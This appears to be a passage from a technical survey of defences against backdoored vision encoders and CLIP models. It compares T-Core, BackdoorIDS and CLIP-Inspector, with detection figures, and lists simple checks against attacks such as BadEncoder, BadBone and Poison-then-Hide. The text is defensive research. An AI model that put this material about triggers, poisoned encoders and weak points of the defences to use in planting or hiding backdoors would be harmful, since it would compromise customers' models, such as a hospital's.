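The older defences mostly ask a tester to recognise something malicious. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is easier to find a few things that are certainly clean and build on those. Their defence, T-Core, covers three ways in which a backdoor can enter a customer's model:

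- through the pre-trained encoder, as in an attack by a malicious provider
- through the customer's training data
- through both at once, with the same trigger, if one dishonest supplier provides the model and the data

The user doesn't need to know which of these has happened, if any. T-Core first selects the most trustworthy 1% of training pictures in each class. These pictures belong to the largest group in their class at several layers of the network and keep the same neighbours from one layer to the next. Zhang and colleagues tested this selection in 225 combinations of dataset, attack and share of poisoned data, and in 212 of them every selected picture was clean.

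T-Core then expands the selection to a tenth of the data and uses it to examine the encoder's channels, the parts of each layer that respond to particular features. It worsens the model's performance, restores it using only trusted pictures, and records which channels contribute to the recovery. It keeps about 90% of the channels and resets the rest to random values. It then trains the reset channels together with a new classifier on a growing pool of trusted pictures.

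Zhang and colleagues tested T-Core against five attacks on encoders and seven on training data, and report that none of 14 older defences matched it. BadBone wasn't among the attacks. A BadBone victim's data are clean, so selecting pictures should be easy. Separating the channels might be harder, because the provider trained the backbone on the customer's task as well as the backdoor, and the same channels may serve both.

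T-Core assumes the user has little computing power but plenty of time, has labelled images, and can change the encoder's weights. It doesn't need a separate set of images known to be clean. It replaces the visual prompt with a new classifier, so a customer who can reach the model only through an online interface can't use it.

Running the defence also takes more skill than Yang and colleagues' victim has. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that a security company could install it on the customer's computers, so the customer would keep control of its private data. That would suit a hospital that can't send its scans elsewhere.

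### BackdoorIDS: checking each picture

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires less from the user, who needs only the encoder and the picture to be checked. The method divides the picture into 256 patches, covers them one after another in random order, and records the encoder's output, the embedding, after each step.

As patches cover more of a clean picture, its embedding changes gradually. The embedding of a triggered picture hardly changes at first, because the trigger dominates the encoder's response, then jumps once the patches cover enough of the trigger. The method groups the embeddings by similarity and raises an alarm if they form more than one group.

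The table gives results for five backdoored encoders, in percent. Clean accuracy after filtering counts every rejected picture as an error. BadVision attacks a model that writes captions, so it has no accuracy figure.

| Attack | Triggered pictures detected | Clean pictures rejected | ASR, before and after filtering | Clean accuracy, before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.78 | 17.38 | 99.48, 4.53 | 79.11, 65.69 |
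| Drupe | 82.75 | 19.18 | 83.05, 7.59 | 74.99, 55.95 |
| BadCLIP (ResNet-50) | 93.08 | 28.38 | 99.61, 6.92 | 57.48, 42.49 |
| BadCLIP (vision transformer) | 95.84 | 25.76 | 99.99, 4.12 | 61.39, 46.92 |
| BadVision | 97.00 | 23.78 | 99.00, 3.00 | – |

The method stops most attacks, but its false alarms are a serious problem. If a customer processes 10,000 pictures, ten of which carry the trigger, the method would catch nine or ten of those at the rates for BadEncoder, but it would also reject about 1,736 clean pictures. Somebody would have to check all the rejected pictures or do without an answer for them. A hospital might accept this for important decisions, but it would be unacceptable for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

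The false-alarm rate depends partly on a setting that the user has to choose. Huang, Li and colleagues use one value for small encoders and one ten times as large for CLIP and similar models. The user therefore needs some technical judgement, but no extra data or training. Speed is less of an obstacle, since each picture takes 0.03 to 0.22 seconds for the first four encoders.

Nobody has reported a test on BadBone. The customer would have to cover patches of the original picture before adding the visual prompt. Otherwise parts of the prompt would be covered too, and that alone might make the embedding change sharply.

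### CLIP-Inspector: repairing one kind of model

CLIP-Inspector examines a whole model instead of single pictures. According to Jin and colleagues, it reconstructs a possible trigger using pictures unrelated to the task, and can then use that trigger to repair the model. They tested seven defences, including CLIP-Inspector, against their own attack, Poison-then-Hide. CLIP-Inspector detected and repaired the backdoor in CLIP. The other six failed to remove the backdoor reliably, substantially reduced accuracy, or stopped working after the customer fine-tuned the model again.

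The defence works only on CLIP models that the customer has adapted with a learned prompt, and the user needs access to the model's internals. It therefore cannot help a customer who uses a ResNet. BadBone has been shown to work on ResNets but has not been tested on CLIP.

### Checks within a non-expert's reach

The table lists four checks that need no specialised defence, with the evidence for each. A customer could run them with the skills that BadBone already requires.

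| Check | Evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the provider's file with the original publisher's copy | Any change to the weights changes the file's checksum | Backdoors in the original, and models that only the provider offers |
| Measure ImageNet accuracy and compare it with the published figure | BadBone lowered it by about four points on ResNet50 | Models without a published figure |
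| Learn the same prompt on a public copy of the model | On CIFAR-10, 91.04% with the backdoored ResNet50 and 51.58% with a clean one | Backdoors made with a different dataset, such as STL-10 |
| Add simple marks to some test pictures | With an untargeted backdoor, a white square raised ResNet50's error rate from 8.08% to 94.88% | Every trigger that the customer doesn't think of |

Comparing files takes the least effort and gives the clearest answer, provided the checksum comes from the original publisher. A checksum from the provider shows only that the download is complete. If the publisher gives no checksum, a customer can download the original and compare the two files.

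The accuracy comparisons can only raise suspicion, since honest tuning has similar effects. Adding marks to pictures can give strong evidence of a backdoor if the customer happens to find the trigger, but finding nothing is very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. A different label mapping might disable the backdoor, though nobody has measured this.

A customer can also avoid the problem by starting from a public model and training a new final layer. In Bahng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 adapted this way was only about three points less accurate than the backdoored model, and CLIP was more accurate. The customer still has to trust the public model's publisher, but that publisher doesn't know the customer's task.
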